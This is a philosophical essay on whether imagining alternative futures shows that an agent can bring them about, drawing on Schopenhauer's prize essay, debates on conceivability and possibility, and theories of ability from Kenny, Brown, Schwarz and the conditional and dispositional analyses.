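# Whether imagined alternative futures show that an agent can control them

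## The argument from imagination to control

An agent that deliberates imagines several futures and usually believes it can bring about any of them. Philosophers have long disagreed about how strongly that belief supports the conclusion that it can. On one view, a person who can picture herself doing either of two things has some evidence that both are open to her. On another, what she can do depends on her skills, her circumstances and perhaps the causes of her choice, and she learns only about her own mind by picturing the options. The dispute is part of the debate on free will, and it also arises in computer science, where engineers build systems that compare predicted futures before they act.

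The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer described the impression in a famous example. A man is standing in the street at six in the evening, after finishing the day's work. He tells himself that he can go for a walk, go to the club, or climb the tower to watch the sunset. He can also go to the theatre, visit one friend or another, or even run out of the gate and never come back. He thinks all of this is up to him, but he does none of it and goes home to his wife, which he considers just as free a choice.

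Schopenhauer then imagines water talking in the same way. It says it can raise high waves, rush downhill, fall in foam, rise as a jet or boil away, but prefers to stay calm in its pond. After each claim he adds in brackets the condition it requires: a storm at sea, a stream bed, a waterfall, a fountain, 80 degrees of heat (the boiling point on the Réaumur scale). Janaway (2012), in *Necessity, responsibility and character*, quotes the whole passage. Schopenhauer concludes that the man, like the water, cannot do what he imagines until its causes occur, and must do it once they do.

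### The prize question

The passage comes from an essay that Schopenhauer wrote for a competition. In 1837 the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences in Trondheim asked whether anyone could prove the freedom of the human will from self-consciousness, meaning a person's awareness of her own willing. Steinsholt recounts in *Arthur Schopenhauer Kan Menneskets frie Villie bevises af dets Selvbevidsthed?* that three people sent in essays and that the Society gave Schopenhauer its gold medal on 26 January 1839. He had to enter anonymously, so he could not rely on the metaphysical system of his earlier and little-read main work. Janaway thinks the essay is arguably better for it.

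Schopenhauer's answer was no, and his argument starts with the meaning of "free". In the ordinary sense, a person is free when nothing prevents her from doing what she wills. Applying that sense to the will itself leads to a regress, because asking whether she can will what she wills raises the same question about the second act of willing, and so on without end. Schopenhauer therefore asks instead whether an act of will follows necessarily from causes sufficient to produce it. A person who looks inward finds wishes, fears and decisions but not what produced them, so she can't rule out by introspection that all of them were necessitated.

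The other half of Schopenhauer's answer is about causation. He holds that every event in the world of experience has a cause that necessitates it, and human actions are events in that world. Someone who believes that some events have no sufficient cause will reject this half but can still accept the first, which concerns only what introspection can show.

Schopenhauer also explained how people come to think otherwise, and imagination is central to his explanation. In a passage quoted by the book-summary site Sloww, he grants that we can imagine a person willing either of two opposite actions, and that the person can do whichever he wills. Untutored people then confuse this with the claim that he can *will* either one in the case at hand. Suppose you come to a corner where you can turn left or right. If you had willed to turn right, and nobody had restrained or drugged you, you would have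 turned right, and the same goes for left. Both statements can be true even if it remains open whether you could have willed to turn right at that corner, in that frame of mind.

The pond in Schopenhauer's comparison lacks a wind, a slope and a fire, while the man seems to lack nothing of that sort, since the theatre is there and his legs work. On Schopenhauer's account, the man lacks a strong enough motive to go. Schopenhauer counts motives as causes, though they work through thought and a storm works by pushing. He accepts that humans, unlike other animals, can think of absent things and weigh one motive against another, which he calls a "relative freedom", but he denies that the weighing leaves the result open. The comparison therefore depends on whether a missing motive puts an action out of a person's reach in the way that a missing storm keeps the pond flat, and theories of ability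 disagree about that.

### The steps

The man in the street does not argue for anything. He makes a list. But the list suggests a piece of reasoning, and one that reaches further than Schopenhauer's question about the will. For any action X:

1. I can imagine a future in which I do X.
2. What I can imagine is possible. So it is possible that I do X.
3. If it is possible that I do X, I am able to do X. So I am able to do X.
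4. So whether X happens is under my control.

Every line sounds natural when X is "go to the theatre tonight". Step 4 needs an additional premise, that whatever I am able to do is under my control, even though it seems to follow directly from the earlier steps.

A defender can offer the steps as evidence rather than proof. On this version, imagining X is some evidence that X is possible, possibility is some evidence of ability, and ability is some evidence of control. This position is harder to refute, but doubt accumulates with each step. If each of the three inferences is right in nine of every ten cases that reach it, the whole chain is right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of cases, or about 73 in 100, and in fewer if any one inference is weaker.

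The next section examines the move from imaginable to possible in step 2 and the move from possible to able in step 3. Step 3 also relies on some account of what an ability is, which is the subject of the section after that. The section on determined choices covers whether step 3 holds if the past already settles what the agent will choose. Step 1 seems safe because people plainly do imagine such futures, but the section on deliberation examines why the imagining brings a sense of openness, and the sections on decision procedures and learned agents cover what corresponds to it in a machine. The discussion of trained agents that mistake luck for control tests step 4. Finally, the section on people and language models that overstate their powers measures the gap between believed and real ability. This gap is called *overconfidence* and is the predicted success rate minus the actual success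 rate, when the difference is positive.

### What "could" means

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "could" (or "can"), which fits every step but means different things in different steps. An ordinary example shows the difference. At ten to nine, Anna is in her kitchen, eight minutes' walk from the station, and thinks, "I could catch the nine o'clock train." She doesn't know that the railway cancelled that train five minutes ago because of a signal fault.

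Anna's thought may mean that the event is conceivable. A situation is *conceivable* if someone can imagine or describe it without finding a contradiction. Anna can picture the platform, the open door and herself stepping through, and no part of the picture conflicts with another. This standard is easy to meet, since she can also picture herself catching the train by flying there over the rooftops.

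To say that it is possible for Anna to catch the nine o'clock train may mean that, for all she knows, she will catch it. This is *epistemic possibility*. Something is epistemically possible for an agent when nothing the agent knows rules it out, so what is possible in this sense depends on who the agent is and what they know at the time. Catching the train is epistemically possible for Anna, but not for the clerk who has just taken it off the departures board.

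Or it may express *metaphysical possibility*, meaning that things could have gone that way regardless of what anyone knows. The signal might not have failed, the train might have run, and Anna might have been on it. The clerk can agree with all of that and still know that Anna will not be on the train.

Other meanings concern what Anna herself can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, a survey of the philosophical literature, defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass is disposed to break when struck, but it has no abilities because it is not an agent. The power to speak French is an ability, but the power to understand it is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. By this definition, Schopenhauer's pond has dispositions but no abilities, so his comparison applies a lesson about dispositions to abilities. He would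 hardly have objected, since he saw no break in how causes work from stones through plants to people.

The encyclopedia further distinguishes between specific and general abilities. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the *specific ability* to serve, because she is in a position to do it here and now. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet or ball, she can still serve in one sense, since she has the training and has served many times. This is her *general ability*, a competence she keeps even when she has no chance to use it.

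Specific ability, then, is competence together with opportunity, which makes general ability the more basic of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the reverse proposal, that having a general ability is having the specific ability across some range of circumstances. For most purposes the order does not matter. It matters more that an *option*, an action open to an agent at the time of choice, requires the specific ability. Serving is an option for the player on the court but not for the player without a racquet.

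Anna has the general ability to catch the nine o'clock. She knows the way, she can walk, and she has caught it on many other mornings. She lacks the specific ability, because there is no train. Her options include walking to the station but not catching the train. So "I could catch the nine o'clock" is true at ten to nine if it describes what she can conceive, what she cannot rule out, what might have been, or what she has the competence to do, but false if it describes an option. Anyone defending the four steps has to keep to one meaning throughout or justify each change.

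### Ability without control

Suppose now that the train does run, and Anna is standing on the platform as it pulls in. She has the competence and the opportunity to board, so boarding is an option. Does she also control whether she leaves on that train?

An agent has *control* over an outcome to the extent that the outcome varies with the agent's choice and turns out as the agent chooses. To judge whether it does, we need *counterfactuals*, which are statements about what would happen if some condition held, usually one that does not. On a quiet morning, Anna controls whether she leaves on the train, because she would leave if she chose to board and would stay if she chose to stay.

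A person may be able to do something without making a difference to whether it happens. If the crowd behind a passenger will sweep her through the doors whether or not she steps forward, she is still able to leave on the nine o'clock. She may even do so deliberately, stepping forward a moment before the crowd would have carried her. But she will leave on it whatever she chooses.

Most real cases lie between the quiet platform and the crush, which is why the definition makes control a matter of degree. One rough measure is the chance of the outcome if the agent chooses it, minus the chance if she chooses against it. Suppose Anna ends up on the train on 95 of every 100 mornings when she chooses to board and on 90 of every 100 when she chooses to stay behind. Choosing to board then raises her chance of ending up on the train by five percentage points. If she looked only at the mornings when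 she chose to board, she would see a 95 per cent success rate and might well credit herself with it.

The words "in the way the agent chooses" matter too. If a faulty booking system gave Anna a seat in the noisy carriage whenever she asked for the quiet one, and vice versa, the outcome would vary with her choice, but she would not control it until she learned of the swap.

In another version of the story, the train runs and the platform is quiet, but Anna stays in her kitchen because she would rather finish her coffee. At ten past nine she says that she could have caught the train. Only her own preference kept her from it. *Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. If it is true, the state of the world long before breakfast already settled that Anna would prefer the coffee. Her choice still made a difference, because she would have caught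 the train if she had chosen to go. That is enough for control as defined above, which concerns what follows from a choice, not where the choice came from. The man in the street at six o'clock has the same kind of control over his evening. Schopenhauer's challenge is that the man could not have chosen any other evening. Philosophers disagree about whether this also takes away his ability to do otherwise.

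The same questions arise for trained machines, and discussing them requires a few terms from computer science. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour actions that bring more reward. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and the *return* is the total reward it collects over one run of a task. A *world model* is a learned predictor of what will follow from an action. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses actions such as running code or opening a web page, and receives the result of each before choosing the next.

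## From imaginable to possible, and from possible to able

Step 2 of the argument goes from what a person can imagine to what is possible. It relies on a principle that David Hume called an established maxim of metaphysics in 1739, that whatever the mind clearly conceives is possible and nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible. He wrote that a golden mountain could exist because we can form the idea of one, but that we regard a mountain without a valley as impossible because we can form no idea of it.

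The main objection is older than Hume's statement of the maxim. In 1641 René Descartes argued that he could clearly conceive of his mind existing without his body, that God could bring about anything he clearly conceived, and that mind and body were therefore distinct. The theologian Antoine Arnauld replied with the example of a man who is certain that a triangle in a semicircle, with the diameter as its longest side, has a right angle. The man has never learned Pythagoras's theorem, and he doubts that the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. If he reasons as Descartes does, he will conclude that God could make a right-angled triangle without this property. No such triangle is possible, but the man finds no contradiction because he doesn't know enough geometry.

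Descartes replied that being unaware of a property is not the same as clearly understanding that the thing lacks it. That seems right, but the reply depends entirely on the word "clearly", and Arnauld's man would have said that he was conceiving clearly too.

He could at least have found his mistake by thinking harder. In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam described mistakes that no amount of thinking would uncover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) presents Kripke's reasoning as a short deduction. Let P stand for "water is H₂O" and □ for "it is necessary that":

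1. P → □P. If water is H₂O, then it is necessarily H₂O.
2. P. Water is H₂O.
3. □P. So water is necessarily H₂O.

Line 1 comes from philosophical reflection. A *possible world* is a complete way reality might have been, and Kripke held that "water" and "H₂O" each name the same stuff in every possible world where they name anything. So if both words name one stuff in our world, they name the same stuff in all those worlds. Line 2 comes from chemistry. Someone in 1700 could have imagined a glass of water with no hydrogen in it and never found a contradiction in the idea. If Kripke is right, that person was imagining some other liquid that looks like water. Putnam described a distant planet with lakes full of such a liquid, and argued that the people there do not have water.

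Line 1 is controversial. Those who accept it still have to decide how much it weakens imagination as a guide to what is possible. The encyclopedia entry raises the question of whether such reasoning is only fallible or completely unreliable. The answer matters to anyone who offers the four steps as evidence rather than proof, because a fallible source can still provide evidence, as eyesight does.

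### Stricter tests

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a more demanding test in 1993. As *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* summarises it, a person is justified in judging that something is possible if she can imagine a world that she takes to verify it. She has to have in mind a situation in which the claim is true, so finding no contradiction isn't enough.

The number 1,763 is not prime (it is 41 × 43), but someone who has not checked will find no contradiction in the claim that it is. She can even picture a mathematics teacher writing it on a list of primes, though she is then imagining only that the teacher believes it is prime. When she tries to imagine the number actually having no divisors other than 1 and itself, she finds that she has nothing to imagine. Yablo's test therefore screens out many cases in which a person has only failed to notice a problem. It does not screen out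 the man in 1700, who sincerely takes his imagined glass to hold water and is justified but mistaken.

The philosopher David Chalmers asks what kind of conceiving would guarantee possibility. He distinguishes what seems conceivable after some thought from what is *ideally* conceivable. A claim is ideally conceivable if it seems conceivable and no better reasoning could undermine that appearance. When someone imagines a situation, it must also be possible to fill in any further detail without contradiction. Arnauld's triangle and the prime number both fail this standard, because a little more work exposes the problem in each.

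Water needs separate treatment, because no one could have learned its chemical formula through better reasoning alone. Chalmers separates two meanings of "water might not be H₂O". The first is that our lakes might turn out to hold Putnam's liquid, in which case we would say that water isn't H₂O. The second is that water, which is in fact H₂O, could have been something else. A person who knows no chemistry can conceive of the first. On Chalmers's account this does correspond to a possible world, but one with different stuff in the lakes.

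Ideal conceivability may well be a perfect guide to metaphysical possibility, though philosophers dispute even that. But people can't tell by introspection whether something they imagine is ideally conceivable, because they would have to know that no better reasoner could find fault with it. Requiring ideal conceivability therefore makes the principle more likely to be true, but leaves people less sure that it applies to any particular thing they imagine.

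### Near and remote possibilities

In 1998 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that imagination is a good guide to what is possible only within a limited range. He compared it with judging distances by eye, which works fairly well for a tree across a field but shouldn't be trusted for the moon. He thought we know a great deal about what is possible in practical life, science and mathematics, and much less about the unusual possibilities that philosophers argue over, such as a mind without a body.

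His reason is that if we can't spell out a remote situation in the relevant detail, we haven't met Yablo's standard, even if we feel that we have. For example, to verify that iron could be transparent, we would have to picture how iron atoms could be arranged to let light through, and almost nobody can do that. It's easy to picture a clear block with the word "iron" attached to it, but that picture leaves out the arrangement of the atoms.

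*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Yablo's test against this argument. Unless it is answered, the argument also threatens everyday judgements of possibility, because we don't spell out everyday possibilities in detail either. Most people who judge that the sofa could go against the other wall have no idea what holds a sofa together at the atomic level. If missing detail disqualifies the transparent iron, it seems to disqualify the sofa too, and then we would know almost nothing about what is possible.

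Anyone who trusts imagination even in everyday cases has to explain why the missing detail is harmless for the sofa. One good explanation is that we make up for it with other knowledge. We have seen sofas move, and we know roughly how heavy they are and how wide the room is. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner (2021), in *The Epistemology of Modality*, a later revision of the same encyclopedia entry, describe the general requirement as one of "friction". Unrestricted imagination will produce water without hydrogen as readily as a sofa in a new place, so it needs some constraint if we are to use it to find out what is possible. Knowledge of how things have behaved before provides that friction for sofas. We have much less such knowledge for transparent iron, and perhaps none for disembodied minds.

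Mallozzi and colleagues also report Robert Nozick's demand that if we have a reliable faculty for judging possibilities, evolution should be able to explain why we have it. This too supports our judgments about ordinary possibilities more than those about remote ones. An animal that often misjudged whether a branch could bear its weight would not survive long, but mistakes about remote metaphysics would not harm it.

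Imagination is a way of applying what people know to a case they have not met. Someone might object that the knowledge is enough without it, since if I know the sizes of the sofa and the wall, I could in principle calculate that the sofa fits. But people rarely do that, and instead picture the sofa turning in the doorway and see whether it sticks. What they imagine can be no more reliable than the knowledge they apply. Anna's picture of herself on the nine o'clock train was consistent with the timetable and the length of her walk, but it was wrong because she hadn't heard about the signal fault.

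Hume, Yablo and Chalmers mostly discuss metaphysical possibility, which is a broad kind. Chalmers gives the example of an object moving faster than a billion metres per second, more than three times the speed of light. We can conceive of it, and perhaps there could have been a world whose laws allow it, but the laws of our world forbid it. An agent who is choosing what to do needs a narrower kind, which Mallozzi and colleagues call practical possibility. It holds particular circumstances fixed, such as the strength of the person who wants the sofa moved. "The sofa could be over there" may be metaphysically true without helping someone whose bad back keeps her from moving it. So when imagination supports step 2 well enough to be useful for step 3, that is because the person has already included facts about herself and her surroundings in what she imagines.

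### Doing something once

The best case for step 3, the move from possible to able, rests on an idea about the meaning of "can". The American philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1976 that saying something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context settles which facts are relevant. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis could, in the sense that his own larynx and nervous system allowed it, but he couldn't given that he had never learned the language. Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 1*, the notes for a seminar on ability at New York University, quotes this passage and describes how the idea became part of the orthodox theory in linguistics. If ability is a kind of possibility, step 3 looks harmless as long as one chooses the right kind.

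A world is *accessible* if it fits the facts that the context holds fixed. ◇p means that p is true in at least one accessible world, and Cp means that the agent can bring it about that p. On the orthodox theory, Cp is just ◇p with a suitable choice of fixed facts.

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny (1976), in *Human Abilities and Dynamic Modalities*, argued that no choice of facts will do. One of the principles he rejected was this:

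p → Cp

The orthodox theory normally implies the principle that if I do something, then I can do it. The actual world always fits the actual facts, so it is one of the accessible worlds. Anything that happens in it therefore happens in at least one accessible world.

Kenny's counterexample is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it, and could not do it again. Kenny adds that Pope Pius XII, who could not speak English in the normal sense, used to address American servicemen in English by reciting a speech that someone else had written. Kenny himself could never remember whether "seize" obeys the rule about *i* before *e*, so he guessed, and about half the time he spelled the word correctly without being able to spell it.

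If Kenny is right about these cases, step 3 fails. Whatever actually happens is possible (p → ◇p), and step 3 amounts to ◇p → Cp. Together these imply p → Cp, so anyone who denies that the darts player is able to hit the bull has to give up step 3, unless the possibility in step 3 is a kind that some actual events lack.

Kenny thought that performances were relevant. People judge each other's abilities by what they do, and sometimes one success is enough, as when a man pushes his wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow on a tightrope, because nobody does that by luck. But people often spell "seize" correctly by luck. If half of a class know the spelling and the other half guess as Kenny did, three-quarters of the class will get it right, and a third of those will have guessed. An imagined success is weaker evidence than either the tightrope crossing or a correct spelling, because it takes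 no effort to imagine the dart going in.

In another of Kenny's cases, an applicant for a job in a German department is asked whether he can speak German. He says yes, because he could learn it by taking classes for three years. He is relying on the principle that whatever I can become able to do, I can already do (CCp → Cp). If someone who doesn't speak German pictures herself chatting in it at a Berlin café, she may be imagining a real possibility for some later year, but speaking German isn't one of her options today.

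A defender of the orthodox theory can still give up p → Cp by holding that only normal worlds are accessible and that the world of the lucky throw is not normal. Logicians have long studied systems of this kind. The darts example shows that ability is not possibility given the actual facts, but ability might still be truth in at least one world of some more carefully chosen sort. Kenny's card example rules out that reply too.

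### Red or black

A pack of ordinary playing cards lies face down. Kenny can pick out, on request, a card that is either red or black, because every card is one or the other. If somebody asks him for a red card, he can't be relied on to produce one, and the same goes for black. So he has the ability to pick a card that is red or black, but neither the ability to pick a red one nor the ability to pick a black one. The principle that fails this time, with ∨ for "or", is:

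C(p ∨ q) → (Cp ∨ Cq)

Suppose that an agent can do something if and only if he does it in at least one accessible world. Kenny can pick a card that is red or black, so he does so in some accessible world. A possible world is complete, so the card he picks there has a definite colour. If it is red, then by the theory he can pick a red card, and if it is black, he can pick a black card. Either way, he has one of the two abilities that we agreed he lacks.

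This proof does not depend on which worlds are accessible. The result is the same whether we hold fixed the state of the agent's muscles, the state of the pack, the normal course of events or anything else. That makes the card example more damaging than the darts example. The problem is inferring an ability from a single favourable world, since any one world always includes facts the agent does not control. The same is true of an imagined future. When a person pictures herself drawing a card, she has to picture it as red or as black or leave the colour vague, and if she pictures a red one, she learns nothing about whether she could draw one on request.

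In darts, where no information is hidden, a moderate player may be quite sure of hitting the board but unable to reliably hit the top half on command, or the bottom half on command. Mandelkern questions how widely this point applies, because Kenny's symbols stand for "can bring it about that", which may behave differently from plain "can". Kenny also argued that the President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not the power to bring it about that Moscow either is or isn't destroyed. This sounds right with "bring it about" in the sentence, but is much less clear without it. The stronger phrase is the relevant one for the argument from imagination, because step 4 ends in a claim about control.

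### Sets of futures

Kenny concluded that possible worlds could not capture the logic of ability. In 1988 the logician Mark Brown showed that they could, if one used them differently. Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 2*, explains the proposal. Each action open to an agent goes with a set of worlds, which are all the ways things might turn out if she performed it. She can bring it about that p if at least one of her actions has p true throughout its set. In symbols:

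Cp = ◇□p

Describing an ability requires both the ◇, which now means "there is an action open to her such that", and the □, which means "however that action turns out".

Suppose that a person can take the top card or leave the pack alone. If she takes the top card, she may get a red card or a black one. "Red or black" is true in both outcomes, so she can bring that about. "Red" is true in only one and "black" only in the other, so she can bring about neither. Similarly, the darts player can't bring about a bull. His throw might land in the bull, and on one occasion it does, but it might also land in the wall, and none of his throws has a bull in every outcome. Brown's formula accounts for both of Kenny's cases with ordinary logical tools. Kenny had suggested something similar, adding a separate symbol for bringing something about and putting the possibility sign in front of it.

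The formula is too strict about what people can't do. A good darts player often hits the bull, but she has no throw that guarantees it. By Brown's standard she can't hit the bull, and hardly anyone would say that. Or suppose I am about to draw a card and will win if it is a club, as one card in four is. I have no way to make sure that I win, but it would be odd to say that I can't win. Mandelkern observes that people seem to want reliable success before they say "can" and reliable failure before they say "can't", so in many cases they hesitate to say either.

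One could relax the guarantee and require p only in enough of the outcomes. That helps with the good player only if she misses rarely, and it doesn't help with the clubs. It seems more natural to treat reliability as a matter of degree, as with Anna's control over whether she leaves on the train. How much reliability an ability needs, and over what range of circumstances, is a question for positive theories of ability.

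Brown's reply also depends on which worlds go into each set. The pack is already in some order, so suppose the seventh card from the top is the queen of hearts. Then taking the seventh card gives a red card in every outcome that keeps the pack in its actual order. Kenny therefore has an action open to him that guarantees a red card, and by the formula he can pick one after all. To avoid this result, the set of outcomes for "take the seventh card" must also include orders that are not the real one but are epistemically possible for Kenny, meaning that he cannot rule them out, and this makes ability depend partly on what the agent knows.

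### The safe

*Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) discusses a case in which only knowledge is missing. Maisy is standing in front of a safe and doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, and if she did, the safe would open. Can she open the safe?

Most people would say that Maisy can't open the safe. But if she can dial the number, it's hard to see why not, since dialling it is all that opening the safe requires. Schwarz answers that "Can she open it?" has two readings. Maisy can open the safe *effectively*, because one of the decisions she could make would in fact open it, but not *transparently*, because she doesn't know which one. If any sequence of ten digits could be the combination, trying all ten billion at ten seconds each would take her more than 3,000 years.

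Ordinary speech uses both readings. "Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds" has the effective reading, since nobody takes it to mean that he can choose to run exactly that time. "Cyril can recite the first ten digits of pi" normally has the transparent reading. Cyril can pronounce the numerals in any order, including the correct one, but if he doesn't know the correct order, we would say that he can't recite them. Some sentences can be read either way. "Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece" is an example if Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite.

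Three claims about Maisy are easy to run together. Let *a* range over the things she could do, and let ∃*a* mean "there is an action *a* such that":

- ∃*a* (*a* would open the safe). This is true, because dialling 448-961-5237 would open it.
- Maisy knows that ∃*a* (*a* would open the safe). This is also true, since she knows that safes have combinations and that she can turn a dial.
- ∃*a* (Maisy knows that *a* would open the safe). This is false, because there is no particular sequence that she knows to be the right one.

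A person can therefore know for certain that some action of hers would produce the result and still be unable to produce it. If she is confident that she could open the safe because she knows a combination exists, her confidence is well founded, but it doesn't help her choose which numbers to enter.

Schwarz argues that we need the transparent reading when we ask what somebody ought to do. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, we would not blame Maisy for failing to open it. An adviser who knows the number could usefully tell her to dial 448-961-5237, but telling her to open the safe would be pointless. The transparent reading is also better for deliberation, because Maisy has to choose among things she knows how to do. Schwarz says she lacks information rather than skill or opportunity. If we count such information as part of the competence that a specific ability requires, Maisy's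 options include dialling any particular sequence but not opening the safe.

We should not also require that an agent believe in her own ability. Schwarz imagines Dotty, who is in a room with one door and wrongly thinks it is locked. She can open it just by deciding to. To allow for her case, Schwarz requires only that an agent know what would work *if* anything would, and Dotty knows this because there is only one door. If the room instead had three doors, with only one unlocked and an alarm that would bolt that one too if she tried either of the others, Dotty could still walk out by choosing the right door. But she would need luck, because she would not know which door to choose even if someone assured her that there was a way out.

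Schwarz uses this distinction to defend the orthodox theory. He keeps the idea that "can" requires only one accessible world, but changes what has to happen there. For Maisy to be able to open the safe transparently, there must be an accessible world in which she opens it transparently, and there is none while she lacks the number. The proof about the cards also fails. In world *w* Kenny knowingly picks a card that is red or black, and the card is in fact red, but he doesn't knowingly pick a red one. So the orthodox theory can survive Kenny's objections if it includes the agent's knowledge in the description of the act. Brown's version also has to include that knowledge, but does so in the choice of worlds.

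Schwarz and Kenny treat luck differently. In Schwarz's example, a time traveller tells Betsy, a darts novice, that she will hit the bull if she throws the next dart. On his account she can now hit the bull, even in the demanding sense, because from her point of view success would be no accident. But she is still a hopeless player, and Kenny thought the contrast between luck and skill was exactly what we care about when we talk about ability. This suggests that Betsy still lacks the ability and merely has good news about her next throw. That news may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to throw, but it is no use to someone choosing a darts team.

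### What imagining still contributes

Maisy can picture the safe swinging open, her hand on the dial and the papers inside, and every detail may be correct. But the picture leaves out the sequence of numbers she needs. She could imagine the door opening after she dials 448-961-5237, but she could just as easily imagine it opening after any other sequence, and she couldn't tell from the pictures which was accurate. Picturing a result, however vividly, is therefore poor evidence of the ability to bring it about. The evidence is better if the person can also picture a route to the result and knows enough about each stage to notice when it would fail.

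Brown's formula suggests a way of using imagination that the four-step argument leaves out. Imagining one future in which an action succeeds supports at most ordinary possibility, ◇p. To support the □ in ◇□p, a person has to hold the action fixed and try to imagine it going wrong. Mallozzi and colleagues mention Lisa, who can fit a beach umbrella and a beach chair into the boot of her car. If she wonders beforehand whether she can, picturing both inside gives her little evidence. It is more useful to ask whether the umbrella is too long, or whether the chair would stop the lid from closing. If she knows the car well and can think of no way for it to fail, she has a decent reason to believe that she can do it. That reason is still only as good as her ability to think of failures, and she could miss one, as Anna did when she didn't think of a cancelled train.

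Imagination can provide evidence of an ability, and it may also help create one. Suppose a man has locked himself out of his house. He left the back window open this morning, and he would remember this if he thought about it, but he is standing at the front door trying to think of a neighbour with a key. Climbing through the window would get him in, so he can get in effectively. Then he pictures the back of the house and remembers the window. He can now identify and choose the action that would have worked, and on Schwarz's demanding reading he may have an ability that he lacked a minute ago. Imagining can't help Maisy in this way, because she doesn't know the number.

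## What an ability consists in

Remembering the open window gets the man into his house only if he is fit enough to climb through it. Theories of ability are general accounts of what must be true of an agent and its surroundings for the agent to be able to do something. Most start from the idea that a person who is able to do something does it when she sets out to. They differ on how reliably doing it must follow from setting out to do it, and on what to say about people who can't set out to do it at all.

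### Trying and succeeding

In 1748 David Hume described liberty as a power to move if we choose to move and to stay still if we choose that, and he added that everyone has it except prisoners in chains. G. E. Moore revived the idea in 1912, and philosophers now call it the *conditional analysis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in terms of trying:

S is able to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

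Many cases fit the view that an agent is able to do whatever she would manage to do if she tried. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2023) describes a philosophy professor in the middle of a talk who is able to take off her shoes and leave the room. She almost certainly won't, but she would manage it if she tried, so ability can't be a matter of how likely someone is to do a thing.

Two counterexamples have nevertheless turned most philosophers against the definition. In 1968 Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of sweets while having a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. A man in that position would get a red sweet if he tried to take one, since there is nothing wrong with his arm, but his aversion makes him unable to touch one. In the second counterexample, a good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. Because she did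 try, it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, but surely a good golfer is able to hole a putt like that.

The theory of counterfactuals that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970 explains both failures. Roughly, "if she tried, she would succeed" is true when she succeeds in the possible world most like ours in which she tries. The golfer does try, so that world is our own, and she misses. The man with the sweets would try only if his aversion lifted, so for him it is a world in which it has lifted. The definition therefore implies that he has an ability he would have only without the aversion.

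Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, call this an averted attempt. They also give the example of Betty, who is in a coma. If she tried to raise her arm, she would raise it, because she would have to be out of the coma to try.

A defender of the conditional analysis can reply to the golfing example that the definition covers only specific ability, so the golfer lacked the specific ability on that one putt but kept her general ability to hole putts of that kind. Vetter and Jaster answer with a smaller failure, in which you try to pick up a coin and it slips. The defender has to say that you lacked the specific ability to pick it up, and that the same is true whenever anybody tries something and fails. That is hard to accept if specific ability is competence together with opportunity, because you seem to have had both.

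The example of the sweets is harder to answer. One could limit the definition to physical ability, which the man has, but people who ask whether he can take a red sweet usually want to know whether he is psychologically able to as well. Donald Davidson proposed replacing "trying" in the definition with having desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable. But the man's aversion keeps him from having the desire, so the same problem returns.

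Christopher Peacocke kept the conditional but added that the person's trying must be a close possibility, one we can't reasonably rely on not happening. This excludes a man whose aversion is a settled part of his character. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the aversion might be a passing mood. A man in such a mood could easily have been in another one, so his trying is a close possibility, but while the mood lasts he is as unable to take the sweet as Lehrer's man.

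These cases bear on Schopenhauer's comparison between the man in the street and the pond. By the conditional analysis, the man is able to go to the theatre because he would get there if he tried, even if he lacks a strong enough motive to go. Lehrer's example shows that a state of mind can sometimes take away an ability, but not that every missing motive does. An adequate theory has to distinguish the man who would rather go home from the man who cannot put his hand in the bowl.

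### Abilities as dispositions

Philosophers once defined fragility in much the same way as ability: a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. But a crystal glass stuffed with polystyrene is still fragile, though the packing would save it from a blow. In the 2000s Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara took such examples to show that a simple conditional is a poor way to define a disposition, and they argued that the conditional analysis of ability fails for the same reason. Vihvelin still defines dispositions with a more complicated conditional, while Fara does without one. All three treat abilities as dispositions. This view is known as the *new dispositionalism*, and its basic form is this:

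S is able to do A if and only if S has a disposition to do A when S tries to do A.

Fara's version also specifies the circumstances in which S tries. The definition handles the missed putt well. Philosophers call anything that blocks a disposition without removing it a *mask*. For example, packing can mask a glass's fragility by preventing the glass from breaking. In Vetter and Jaster's examples for abilities, a few drinks or a rocking boat may stop someone from doing a handstand she is generally able to do. Likewise, a bump in the turf may mask the golfer's disposition to hole short putts.

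The definition does less well with the sweets. The man's eyes, nerves and muscles are in the condition that normally lets a person pick something up when he tries. So he seems to have the disposition, and by the definition he is able to take a red sweet.

Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to a condition it cannot be in. On his view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall so that nobody can drop it no longer has a disposition to bounce when dropped. Similarly, the man has no disposition to take a sweet when he tries, because he can't try. Randolph Clarke finds this implausible, and I think most readers will agree with him about the ball, since its bounciness depends on the rubber, which the nail doesn't change.

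Vihvelin replies that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions, and that which ones belong in it depends on the context. The man has the disposition to take the sweet if he tries, but he may lack others, such as the disposition to form intentions in response to his desires and beliefs. So in one conversation it is fair to say that he is able to take the sweet but unable to try, and in another that he can't take it.

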